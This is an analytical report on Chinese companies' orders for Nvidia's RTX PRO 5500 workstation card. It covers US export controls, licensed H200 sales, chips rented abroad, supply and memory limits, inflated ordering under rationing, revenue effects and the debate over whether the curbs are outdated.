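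The second obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type that Chinese AI chips use. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for advanced versions. Since the United States tightened its controls on this memory in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on unofficial dealers, who typically charge several times the price abroad, according to Reuters's sources. Huawei says it has developed its own high-bandwidth memory for the 950 series, but has not said where or how it is manufactured.

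The RTX PRO 5500 avoids both obstacles. TSMC makes its processor for Nvidia, and the card uses graphics memory instead of stacked memory. Every card that reaches China therefore adds to the country's computing power without taking factory space or scarce memory from Huawei and Cambricon.

New Chinese products will help only gradually. Xu said the 950PR was available in small volumes and that large deliveries of 950DT systems would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei plans to launch the next-generation 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 虎嗅网 reported that Xu expected the global supply of AI chips to catch up with demand only around 2029, and possibly later in China.

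### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. A foreign cloud provider buys the chips and installs them, most often in Southeast Asia, and engineers in China send their programs and data over the network. For years US controls restricted shipping the hardware much more tightly than using it remotely, so Chinese developers could use chips that Nvidia could not sell them.

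The companies used rented chips mainly for training, and renting became a crucial workaround for developers of the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 2 December. The report doesn't give the total number of chips rented, but difficulties at the start-ups Z.AI and Moonshot AI suggest it was large. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, warned that losing its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. If development time depended only on computing power, at least half of Moonshot's computing power would have been abroad. This estimate is crude, and Moonshot has an interest in stressing the damage.

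Nvidia began to limit these rentals itself in early November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, and Downing, two days later, reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from customers outside China. This is a supplier's condition, not a law, but a provider that depends on Nvidia for new chips can hardly ignore it.

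The effect depends on the provider's current customers. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, $70 million of it from China. If its other revenue stays at $30 million, it can keep at most $28.8 million of its Chinese business, a cut of 59%. To keep all its Chinese customers, it would have to increase its other revenue to about $73 million. A provider that already earns most of its money outside China would not have to change anything and could take on more Chinese work.

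The requirement would therefore hurt Chinese companies most when they rent from providers that exist largely to serve them. Big international cloud companies could take on some of that business, but BIS's November licence rule for overseas data centres made that harder too.

The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to about $2.8 million by early November, a sign of the shortage. That would buy 245 RTX PRO 5500s at the price in the Chinese orders. Some buyers evidently do not regard the workstation card as a substitute for Nvidia's fast, closely linked chips.

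### Licensed H200s

The H200 would be the best purchase of the three alternatives on price and speed, but Beijing's import decisions have kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland. The trade was small until the summer of 2026, according to Nvidia's accounts.

Nvidia disclosed that since February the US government had allowed it to sell small quantities of H200s to certain Chinese customers, and that it had not sold all the chips permitted. These sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to 虎嗅网. That revenue was $89 billion, so the H200 sales came to less than $890 million. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, Nvidia sold fewer than 33,000 under the licences that quarter.

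That quarter ended before ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. Even so, Nvidia's disclosure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong by early November, unless most of them arrived after July or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales.

Scarcity has pushed prices in the mainland far above those in the licensed trade. Sellers there were asking 6 million yuan, almost $900,000, for a server with eight H200 chips. Eight chips at $27,000 each cost $216,000, and the rest of the server accounts for only part of the difference.

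Nvidia's revenue forecast of $108 billion for the quarter to October included nothing for data-centre computing in China. The company also told investors that it would struggle to offer a competitive data-centre product that both the American and Chinese governments would approve for wide sale.

### Spending plans and the size of the order

No report breaks down the three million cards by buyer, so we can't directly compare each company's order with its budget. One source told Reuters that Tencent had originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. That amount would buy roughly 390,000 RTX PRO 5500s if Tencent bought nothing else from Nvidia.

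If the three companies split the order equally, Tencent's share would be a million cards costing $11.4 billion, two and a half times that budget. Tencent may have ordered much less than a third, may expect deliveries to continue into 2028, or may have inflated its request in the hope of receiving a larger share. If it ordered a million cards and received 5% to 10% of them, it would pay between $570 million and $1.1 billion, well within the budget.

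Reuters's estimate that China's AI chip market is worth $50 billion also suggests that the orders exceed what buyers expect to purchase. The three companies' orders equal 70% of that, and the six million cards ordered by all Chinese customers would cost more than the entire market. The comparison is weaker if the estimate excludes workstation cards or if the deliveries take several years.

The December report gives the direction of Alibaba's and ByteDance's spending but no totals. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips and related hardware overseas. It also had a long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that it might lower the target, which would reduce its capital spending. ByteDance's best-documented plan, which it was considering in September, is to buy up to a million RTX PRO 5500s, valued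 at up to $13.4 billion.

Four people told Reuters that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers:

- **Tencent** might give domestic suppliers up to half of the money it had set aside for Nvidia hardware, whether rented or bought, and most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. It may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, but Huawei was likely to remain its largest domestic supplier.
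- **Alibaba** planned to spend more on chips from T-Head.
- **ByteDance** planned to spend more on chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

The companies had not settled the amounts, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rule. They did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment.

If Tencent moved half of its planned 30 billion yuan to the best Chinese chips, it could buy only about 60,000 Ascend 950DTs at the September price, assuming Huawei could supply them. Reuters's sources doubted that Chinese factories could meet the extra demand, and three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. One said Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027. The companies may therefore leave part of the money they had set aside for Nvidia unspent.

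Despite the shift, the three companies may still want the RTX PRO 5500. Chinese orders for the card had reportedly passed ten million by then. The new US restrictions threaten rented chips in particular, and a company that loses access to those has more reason to want cards it can install in China.

### Which shortage the card would relieve

The card would mainly ease the shortage of inference capacity inside mainland China. ByteDance doubled its purchases from Iluvatar to try to reduce that shortage, and the 950PR was too scarce to fill it. With 5% to 10% of the order, the three companies would receive as much memory bandwidth as 44,000 to 87,000 H200s provide. The lower figure is more than twice what ByteDance and Tencent received in August.

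The order would do much less to replace the training capacity the companies stand to lose abroad. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters within two years, 凤凰网 reported. At 16 bytes per parameter, the smallest of these models would need about 1,900 RTX PRO 5500s just to hold it in memory during training. Finishing the training in a reasonable time would take many times more cards, which would have to exchange data over slow connections.

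The companies could still gain some training capacity by moving chatbots onto workstation cards and training models on the H200s and Ascend chips that now answer users' questions. How much they would gain depends on how they currently divide their chips between training and chatbots, which none of them has disclosed.

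## How many cards Nvidia can deliver, and how investors reacted

Nvidia will probably deliver tens of thousands of RTX PRO 5500s to China by early March 2027 and a few hundred thousand over the whole year. Chinese orders had passed ten million by December. Reported production figures of up to three million cards a year are much higher than the delivery estimate, but they fit poorly with what Nvidia has told its customers. Filling a tenth of the three companies' order would bring Nvidia less than three days' revenue.

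### The supply figures compared

| Date | Reported by | Figure | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Reuters | Partners may receive 5% to 10% of what they requested | Not stated |
| 20 October | Reuters | At most 3 million cards made worldwide | 2027 |
| 20 October | Reuters | Chinese orders above 6 million | Up to that date |
| Early November | Bloomberg | Tens of thousands of cards for Chinese buyers, about 1% of orders | About four months, to early 2027 |
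| 2 December | The Information | Chinese orders above 10 million | Up to that date |
| 2 December | The Information | 6 million cards planned | The next one to two years |

Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) reports that Chinese AI laboratories expect Nvidia to meet 1% of demand. That is much lower than the 5% to 10% Reuters reported two weeks earlier, but the two figures probably cover different periods. One percent of six million cards is 60,000. Commercial shipments start in January at the earliest, so nearly all of those cards would have to ship in January and February, at about 30,000 a month. A full year at that rate would bring 360,000 cards, or 6% of six million, which is within Reuters's range.

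The two order totals don't conflict either, because they are six weeks apart. The production figures agree only if Nvidia needs two years to make the six million cards. If it plans to make them in one year, either it has doubled its planned production since October or one of the reports is wrong.

The production and delivery figures are harder to reconcile. If Chinese buyers get 5% to 10% of six million cards, they will receive 300,000 to 600,000. If Nvidia makes three million cards in 2027, customers elsewhere would have to buy at least 2.4 million, worth $27 billion at the Chinese price. Nvidia's business outside data centres had revenue of $8.2 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $33 billion, including all of the company's gaming cards. It is hard to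 believe that sales of a single workstation card outside China could nearly double that business.

There are several ways to reconcile the figures. Reuters's source said Nvidia could make "no more than" three million cards, which may be a ceiling rather than a plan. The warning about 5% to 10% may apply to only part of the market, since 권 writes that Nvidia gave it to some of its customers, or only to the first deliveries. The December report widens the gap, because six million cards would cover up to 60% of ten million orders.

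Each of the October supply figures came from one person, so they are uncertain. The lower figures deserve more weight for now because they reflect what Nvidia has told its customers and are consistent with Bloomberg's later report on the buyers' expectations.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for about half of the six million cards ordered by October. If Nvidia divided the first 60,000 cards in proportion to orders, the three companies would receive about 30,000. Those cards would have as much memory bandwidth as 8,700 H200s, which is fewer H200s than ByteDance alone received in August.

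### Have the samples arrived?

Nvidia promised early samples for December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, but there was no confirmed delivery by 5 December. The report of early pre-training tests is the best hint of a delivery, if 정 is right that the companies used the RTX PRO 5500 and not a related card.

Engineers will learn from the samples how fast the card is and whether their software runs well on it. The first useful evidence of how many cards Nvidia will deliver will come from the commercial shipments, which still have to pass Chinese customs.

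### Why Nvidia cannot simply make more

Stan wrote that two of Reuters's sources expect Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, the data-centre platform that follows Blackwell, starting in 2027. Nvidia sells Rubin processors mainly in large systems called Vera Rubin, which also contain its Vera central processors. These systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). By comparison, three million RTX PRO 5500s would bring in $34.2 billion over a year.

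Nvidia is also short of supply for its most important products. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". In November it raised the forecast to about 75%. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia could sell more Rubin systems if it had more parts, so it has little reason to divert production to a workstation card.

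Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip sells for $27,000 in China and its processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which works out to $33 per square millimetre of silicon. The RTX PRO 5500 sells for $11,400 and its processor measures about 750 square millimetres, or $15 per square millimetre. The difference in profit is smaller than the difference in price, because the H200 also needs expensive stacked memory, but Nvidia still has good reason to put data-centre chips first when silicon is scarce.

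TSMC makes Rubin's processors with a newer process (3-nanometre) than the RTX PRO 5500's, so cancelling some Rubin orders would not immediately yield more workstation cards. The two products compete for manufacturing capacity more gradually, as TSMC converts older equipment to the newer process. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 70 processors of the RTX PRO 5500's size, so three million cards would need at least 43,000 wafers on the older process.

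Memory supply is the other likely limit. The card uses ordinary graphics memory rather than high-bandwidth memory, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both kinds and have to divide their factories between them. Each card has 28 memory modules, so three million cards would need 84 million, enough memory for almost eight million GeForce RTX 5090s.

Nvidia has faced this problem before with a similar card, the RTX PRO 6000. TrendForce's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Shipments Expected to Rise Amid Market Uncertainties* (2025) cited Avril Wu, a senior vice president at the research firm, who warned that tight memory supply could limit its shipments. Wu also expected the version for China to offer poor performance for its price.

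Memory has since become more expensive. S&P Global (2026) noted in September that Nvidia's management expected rising memory costs to reduce its margins. In November Nvidia forecast a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, down from 74.9%. On the $130 billion of revenue it expects, that decline would reduce gross profit by about $4.4 billion, more than it would earn by filling a tenth of the three companies' order. Other costs also affect the margin, and Reuters's sources named TSMC capacity, not memory, as the constraint on the RTX PRO 5500. But the card is especially exposed to a memory shortage because it has 84 GB.

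### Why buyers order more than they need

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed the inflated orders that rationing encourages, a practice known as shortage gaming, in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, a paper on why orders swing more widely than sales. In their model, the supplier's output is uncertain. If orders exceed it, the supplier divides the output in proportion to what each customer ordered:

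Cards received = total supply × own order ÷ all orders

Suppose that three companies each need 100,000 cards and the supplier has 150,000.

| | A orders | B and C each order | A receives | B and C each receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All order what they need | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Only A doubles its order | 200,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| All double their orders | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

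If Company A doubles its order, it gets more cards and B and C get fewer. B and C have the same incentive to double theirs, and once all three have done so, each receives what it would have got by being honest. The supplier now has orders for 600,000 cards when the companies need 300,000, and it fills 25% of those orders instead of 50%.

In the model, customers limit their orders because supply might be plentiful, and a company that ordered twice what it needs would then have to take all of it. This risk looks small for the RTX PRO 5500, because Nvidia has warned of deliveries of 5% to 10% of orders. A company with too many cards could probably also resell them at a good price, since the discontinued RTX PRO 6000D has doubled in price in China.

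A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10% of its order has to ask for a million. If buyers expected to receive only 5% to 10%, the order for three million cards could reflect a real need for 150,000 to 300,000. This assumes the buyers knew the percentage before they ordered, but Nvidia's warning seems more like a response to the orders. The real need is probably between these numbers and three million, and the public evidence does not narrow it much further. Tencent's 2027 budget for Nvidia chips is far too small for an equal share of the order, which suggests some exaggeration.

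Some orders may also be duplicates. Lee and colleagues described memory chip shortages in the 1980s, when computer makers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Only Nvidia makes the RTX PRO 5500, but a Chinese company can ask several server manufacturers for the same cards, and each may pass the request on. It is not known whether the six million or the ten million includes such duplicates.

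The growth in orders after October is consistent with shortage gaming. Customers learned that they might get 5% to 10% of their orders, then that they might get 1% in the first months, and total orders rose by about two thirds. If Nvidia still planned to send China 300,000 to 600,000 cards, the larger orders would only have reduced the share it could fill to between 3% and 6%.

But real demand also had reasons to grow in those weeks. BIS's November rule on overseas data centres threatened Chinese companies' access to rented chips, which made any card that can enter China more valuable. More companies may also have placed orders. The totals alone are not enough to separate these causes.

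Nvidia has not made public how it allocates the cards. Lee and colleagues recommended that suppliers in a shortage divide their goods according to past sales instead of current orders, because buyers then gain nothing by exaggerating their orders. That rule would favor ByteDance, reportedly China's largest buyer of Nvidia chips in 2025. Suppliers can also demand deposits or refuse cancellations, which would make orders much better evidence of what buyers need. There are no reliable reports of the terms of this order.

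High prices for Nvidia hardware in China show that the shortage is real, but they are little help in estimating whether it is half a million cards or several million.

### What the deliveries would be worth

The table shows the total value of the cards at the reported price of $11,400 each, compared with Nvidia's average daily revenue of about $1.27 billion in its latest quarter.

| Cards delivered | What the number represents | Revenue | Days of Nvidia's revenue |
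|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1% of six million | $0.7 billion | 0.5 |
| 150,000 | 5% of three million | $1.7 billion | 1.3 |
| 300,000 | 10% of three million | $3.4 billion | 2.7 |
| 600,000 | 10% of six million | $6.8 billion | 5.4 |
| 3,000,000 | Reported worldwide maximum for 2027 | $34.2 billion | 27 |

Nvidia may receive less than this, because distributors and server manufacturers could keep part of the price. 정 calculates that six million cards at $11,000 each would bring in $66 billion over one to two years. Orders for ten million cards total $114 billion at sticker price, about as much as Nvidia earned from all its products in the quarter.

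Nvidia reported on 17 November that revenue reached a record $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres provided $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, give or take 3%, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

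This assumption doesn't necessarily exclude the RTX PRO 5500. The card's export status depends on its label as a workstation product, which would be hard to reconcile with counting its sales as data-centre revenue. The $130 billion forecast could therefore include some sales of the card to China. They would make little difference, because the quarter ends on 31 January and includes at most one month of commercial shipments. Even the full 60,000 cards would be worth much less than the forecast's $3.9 billion margin of error.

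The card will matter somewhat more in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's revenue for the last three quarters of fiscal 2027 should be about $342 billion, including the forecast for the final quarter. If revenue grew 75% from that amount alone, it would reach almost $600 billion. The three companies' expected purchases would make up less than 0.6% of that, and all three million cards would make up less than 6%.

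Selling three million of the cards a year would add $8.6 billion a quarter to the revenue of Nvidia's graphics business, slightly more than the company's current quarterly sales of everything outside data centres.

### The market reaction

It is unclear whether the news moved any of the companies' shares. 권's account from the following morning covers the orders, the shortage and the delivery schedule, but does not mention any change in share prices. Comparing share prices on 20 October is also difficult because Stan's article appeared two minutes after trading opened in New York and five and a half hours after it closed in Hong Kong. Nvidia's shares and Alibaba's New York shares could respond that day, but Tencent's Hong Kong shares and those of mainland chipmakers such as Cambricon probably could not until 21 October.

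Investors had little reason to move Nvidia's share price much. An order raises a company's value when it leads to more sales, but Nvidia already expected to sell every RTX PRO 5500 it could make. An order for one million cards would have produced about the same revenue in 2027 as an order for three million, unless the extra demand let Nvidia raise the price or led it to expand production.

The effect on Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon is harder to predict. The orders suggest that their largest customers still prefer Nvidia when they can get it, but the chipmakers could benefit from the shortage because most of those customers will have to look elsewhere for computing power.

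Nvidia's growth forecast matters more to its investors than a partly filled Chinese order. The five percentage points that the company added to the forecast in November are worth more than $17 billion, at least five times what it would earn by filling 5% to 10% of the three companies' order. Even without China, revenue for the quarter to October was almost 10% higher than the $105.4 billion that analysts expected before Nvidia's August results, according to the consensus that S&P Global reported.

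Other news also makes it impossible to isolate the order's effect on Nvidia's share price in November. On 12 November the company announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after disclosing personal conduct that broke its rules. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, judged that Nvidia had shown it could operate without its founder but had not shown who would set its long-term direction. *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, listed the change of leadership, the new US export rule and pressure on margins as the main uncertainties after the results. The export rule affects Nvidia's sales to data centres outside China, a far larger business than the workstation cards it can deliver to Chinese buyers.

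## Nvidia's case that the export curbs are outdated

Nvidia responded to the Reuters report by calling the US curbs "outdated". That is true of the main limit on computing speed, which BIS set just below the level of a chip from 2020. The order also shows that the limits steer Chinese demand towards weaker American products. It gives less support to the rest of Nvidia's case, because companies asking for three million Nvidia cards have not chosen to replace Nvidia with Chinese suppliers. Some supporters of the controls agree that the limits are outdated but want stricter ones.

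### What Nvidia's response confirms

The headline of Stan's article quotes one word from Nvidia's response, "outdated". If the unnamed spokesperson in HardverFokusz.hu's account spoke for Nvidia, the company also acknowledged growing demand, but that does not confirm an order for three million cards, their price, or the warning about deliveries.

The complaint explains the demand for the card better than it explains the shortage. Chinese companies want a workstation card for their chatbots because US rules keep better chips from them. But Nvidia expects to fill only a small part of the orders because production is limited. Looser rules would not create more factory space, but they could let Nvidia make better use of it. If Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500 to meet the speed limit, it has switched off a quarter to a third of each processor's AI performance.

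"Outdated" presumably refers to the limits themselves, and it fits a broader argument that Nvidia's executives have made since 2025. They say the controls push Chinese buyers towards domestic rivals and have cost Nvidia nearly all of its Chinese data-centre business. They also say the United States gains when Chinese developers use American technology.

### A speed limit based on a 2020 chip

BIS has used a computing threshold of 4,800 since its first chip rule in 2022. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip announced in 2020, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives:

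312 × 16 = a TPP of 4,992

The A100 is 4% over the limit, so officials evidently set the limit there to cover it. The H200, which Nvidia announced in 2023, has more than three times the A100's TPP, and Nvidia has since released two more generations. The reported memory limit of 1,400 GB per second is also low by current standards. Even the first A100 could read 1,555 GB per second, and the B300 reads 8,000.

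On hardware alone, Nvidia is right. But a fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the best available products as chips improve, and the officials who wrote the controls wanted that, so the threshold's age is not a defect under their policy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

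The government has also changed the rules several times. It rewrote the tests in 2023 and restricted fast memory in April 2025, only 18 months before Nvidia's complaint. In January 2026 it opened a licensing route for chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, more than four times the old threshold of 4,800. This partly supports Nvidia's case, since BIS no longer assumes that every data-centre chip above the old threshold is too dangerous to sell to China, though it still wants to examine each sale.

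The speed limit may also have become too generous in one respect. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 can do about 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers or 1,200 trillion with 4-bit numbers. As engineers learn to run more models at 4 bits, they can get up to four times as many useful operations from a chip with the same TPP. However, the limit becomes more restrictive as hardware elsewhere improves.

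The order shows that the 4,800 limit affects what people buy. Either a sensible limit or an obsolete one would have that effect, so the order doesn't establish whether 4,800 is the right number.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Fortune described Huang in August 2025 as a longtime critic of the controls who complained that they would encourage Chinese alternatives. That spring, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the restrictions had spurred China to innovate and that losing the market would benefit Nvidia's foreign competitors in China and worldwide, according to Computer Weekly.

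In the October order, buyers who would have preferred an H200 or B300 ordered a weaker Nvidia card. The order is good evidence for this kind of substitution, but not for the other kind the argument predicts.

The order is evidence against a shift to Chinese rivals. 권 concludes that it shows demand for Nvidia products remains high despite China's efforts to replace them. The three buyers asked for Nvidia cards that may never arrive, although they could have waited for Huawei's new chips and Alibaba could have relied more on its own chip unit. The order does not refute Huang, because Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers had no spare chips to sell, but it suggests that many customers turn to Chinese chips out of necessity.

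After BIS's November rule, the three companies reportedly decided to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. This is better evidence for Huang's argument, because it is what we would expect if he were right.

Higher prices and guaranteed customers give Huawei and Cambricon more to spend on research, but the extra money may not produce better chips. 권 notes that limited access to advanced manufacturing equipment makes it hard for China to close the gap with American companies. The controls on equipment therefore restrict what Chinese chipmakers can make for the customers that the controls on chips give them.

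China would also have built its own chips without the 2022 rules. Huawei announced the first Ascend processors in 2018, when Nvidia could still sell its best products in China, and Beijing told companies to stop buying the RTX PRO 6000D and the H20 when Washington was willing to allow them. Huang's supporters could reply that the controls made Beijing more determined. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US Chinas larger agendas* describes Beijing's pressure on companies to drop American suppliers as a response to the US curbs. No one knows how much of that pressure would disappear if Washington loosened the limits, but the long delay over the H200 suggests that much of it would remain.

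### From near monopoly to "effectively nothing"

Huang has given several versions of the market-share claim. In May 2025, at a trade fair in Taipei, he said Nvidia's share in China had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%, and called the export controls a failure. By October 2025 he was saying it had fallen from 95% to zero. In its article on the order, Reuters repeated the claim, describing a fall from a near monopoly to "effectively nothing" in the market for AI data-centre chips.

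These are the estimates of an interested executive. Nvidia's accounts support the direction of the claim, but they show a less complete collapse.

| Period | What Nvidia sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2024 | All products billed to China | $3.7 billion |
| Quarter to July 2025 | All products billed to China | $2.8 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Licensed H200s for China | Less than $0.9 billion |
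| Quarter to October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips for China | $2.4 billion |

Fortune's figures for the first two rows show a 24% fall in a year. They include gaming cards and other products, so Nvidia's business in China as a whole shrank far less than its share of the data-centre market. The figures also go by the customer's billing country, which can differ from the country where the chips are used. Nvidia told investors, for example, that products billed to Singapore almost always went elsewhere.

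The last row is harder to reconcile with "effectively nothing". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Kress had told investors in 2025 that China's market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion. If that is the yearly total, an average quarter is worth $12.5 billion, and Nvidia's sales were about 19% of it. The estimate is crude, and some of the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong, but a share near a fifth, even for one quarter, means Nvidia has not lost the whole market.

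The recovery was short. On the November earnings call, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that this raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing. Nvidia's share of new data-centre chips was therefore probably close to zero again by late November, as Huang had said.

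Huang's category doesn't include workstation cards. If Nvidia delivered 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s to China in 2027, they would bring in $3.4 billion, about 7% of a $50 billion market. Most of them would do the same work as data-centre chips, but Nvidia could still report no data-centre sales in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* suggests that the trade in export-compliant chips was already large. A fair measure of Nvidia's position would count all the chips that Chinese companies use for AI, including those they rent abroad, and would be well above zero.

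The claim also blames only one government. Washington was responsible for much of the fall in 2025, because its April licence requirement for the H20 stopped sales of Nvidia's main product for China. In 2026 the main obstacle was Chinese customs, and higher US limits would not have got the H200 through. The Next Web observed that President Trump's comments on the H200 presented Beijing's purchasing policy, not the US controls, as the active limit on Nvidia's sales.

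### The argument about software

Nvidia argues that developers' reliance on CUDA, its software platform, wins influence for the United States as well as customers for the company. In a statement against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, a plan to limit chip exports worldwide, Nvidia called leadership in computing and software "a cornerstone of American strength and influence worldwide". Kress asked in 2025 whether one of the world's largest AI markets "will run on American platforms".

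Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, supported this argument in July 2025, saying that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best products.

The order fits the first half of this reasoning, since compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA software is one reason to prefer the RTX PRO 5500 to a Huawei chip with faster memory. But the buyers want the cards mainly for inference, which probably depends on CUDA less than training does. Running a finished model requires a fairly small set of operations, and once engineers have written them well for Huawei's Ascend chips, thousands of servers can use the same code. DeepSeek's software components for Ascend already make this easier.

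All three buyers are investing in Chinese chips while they order from Nvidia. American sales might slow this work by reducing the need for it, or they might give the companies enough computing power to keep growing until their own chips are ready. Telling these possibilities apart would take years of evidence about which software Chinese developers use, which a single order can't provide.

Another problem with Nvidia's reasoning is that Chinese dependence on CUDA gives Washington influence only if Washington might cut off the supply, although the dependence plainly benefits Nvidia either way. The possibility of a cutoff is one reason Chinese companies are developing alternatives. If the United States promised never to interrupt sales, the dependence would last longer but give Washington less leverage.

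### What the order suggests about the controls

Supporters of the controls can cite the same order as evidence that the controls work. Matching one H200's computing speed with capped RTX PRO 5500s would cost 39% more and draw 2.8 times as much power. Buyers would not choose this if Chinese factories could supply enough good chips, or if smuggling and foreign rentals could meet the demand. Downing wrote in November that Nvidia computing power rented abroad and compliant Nvidia cards were both running short.

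Chinese executives have described this effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot's warning about losing its rented chips is a more recent example.

This argument is persuasive about the burden the controls impose but less persuasive about their purpose. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* notes that Washington fears the best chips would advance China's AI and help its military. A shortage of chips for Doubao and Yuanbao burdens ByteDance and Tencent, but it does not show that China's most advanced models or its armed forces are falling behind. A government might also give advanced models and the military priority when chips are scarce, leaving ordinary chatbot users to bear most of the shortage.

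Still, inference cards can do harm even if they are only used to answer chatbot questions, because they free better chips for training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that only well-enforced controls could prevent China from getting millions of chips, which he considered decisive for the balance of power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls.

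A third objection is that cards for China use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need. The H200 rule protects US customers' orders, but the RTX PRO 5500 has no such condition. The objection has limited force for the largest American AI companies, because Nvidia already prioritises the data-centre products they buy. It applies more directly to American engineers and film studios that want the same workstation card. One US reseller's asking price was 58% above the price in the Chinese orders.

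### Outdated because they are too loose

The limits apply to each chip, and BIS does not cap how many compliant cards a Chinese company may buy. This approach made more sense when AI work required a few thousand of the fastest chips with fast connections between them. For inference, a company can use a larger number of slower chips instead, at a higher cost.

If Nvidia filled a tenth of the three companies' order, the 300,000 cards would have the combined computing speed of about 91,000 H200s, assuming Nvidia has capped them. That is close to what Nvidia sold to China under licence in its latest quarter, when sales of $2.4 billion equalled about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. The H200s went through licence reviews, laboratory tests and checks on remote users, none of which the workstation cards would need.

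The 2023 performance-density test addressed this problem only for data-centre chips. The April 2025 limit on fast memory closed another gap, which the Institute for Progress had pointed out. Products like the RTX PRO 5500 remain possible after both changes.

Officials have also worried about gaps unrelated to chip speed. In June 2026, members of the Trump administration feared that Chinese companies had acquired banned Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). By the end of November, PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a wider debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. Many Washington critics of the existing rules would therefore agree with Nvidia that the rules are outdated but reject its remedy.

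Writing a tighter rule is not easy. The simplest change would be to apply the data-centre density test to every card. The RTX PRO 5500 would then need a licence, but so would many ordinary gaming cards. The GeForce RTX 5070, a mid-range product, has an advertised speed of 988 AI TOPS and a processor of about 263 square millimetres:

988 × 2 = a TPP of 1,976

1,976 ÷ 263 = a density of 7.5

That is above the threshold of 5.92, so a rule meant for ByteDance's data centres would also cover a gaming card. BIS could avoid this by limiting the number of cards each customer may receive, or by requiring a licence only for large orders. The H200 rule already contains a quantity limit, but such a limit would be harder to enforce for workstation cards, which pass through many distributors and server makers and are easy to resell.

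Nvidia could fairly object that such rules would also block the product that keeps its remaining Chinese customers. The two sides disagree about whether those sales benefit the United States or are a gap in its export controls. The size of the order does not settle this, because it makes the sales look both more valuable to Nvidia and more worrying to its critics.

### Nvidia's interest in the argument

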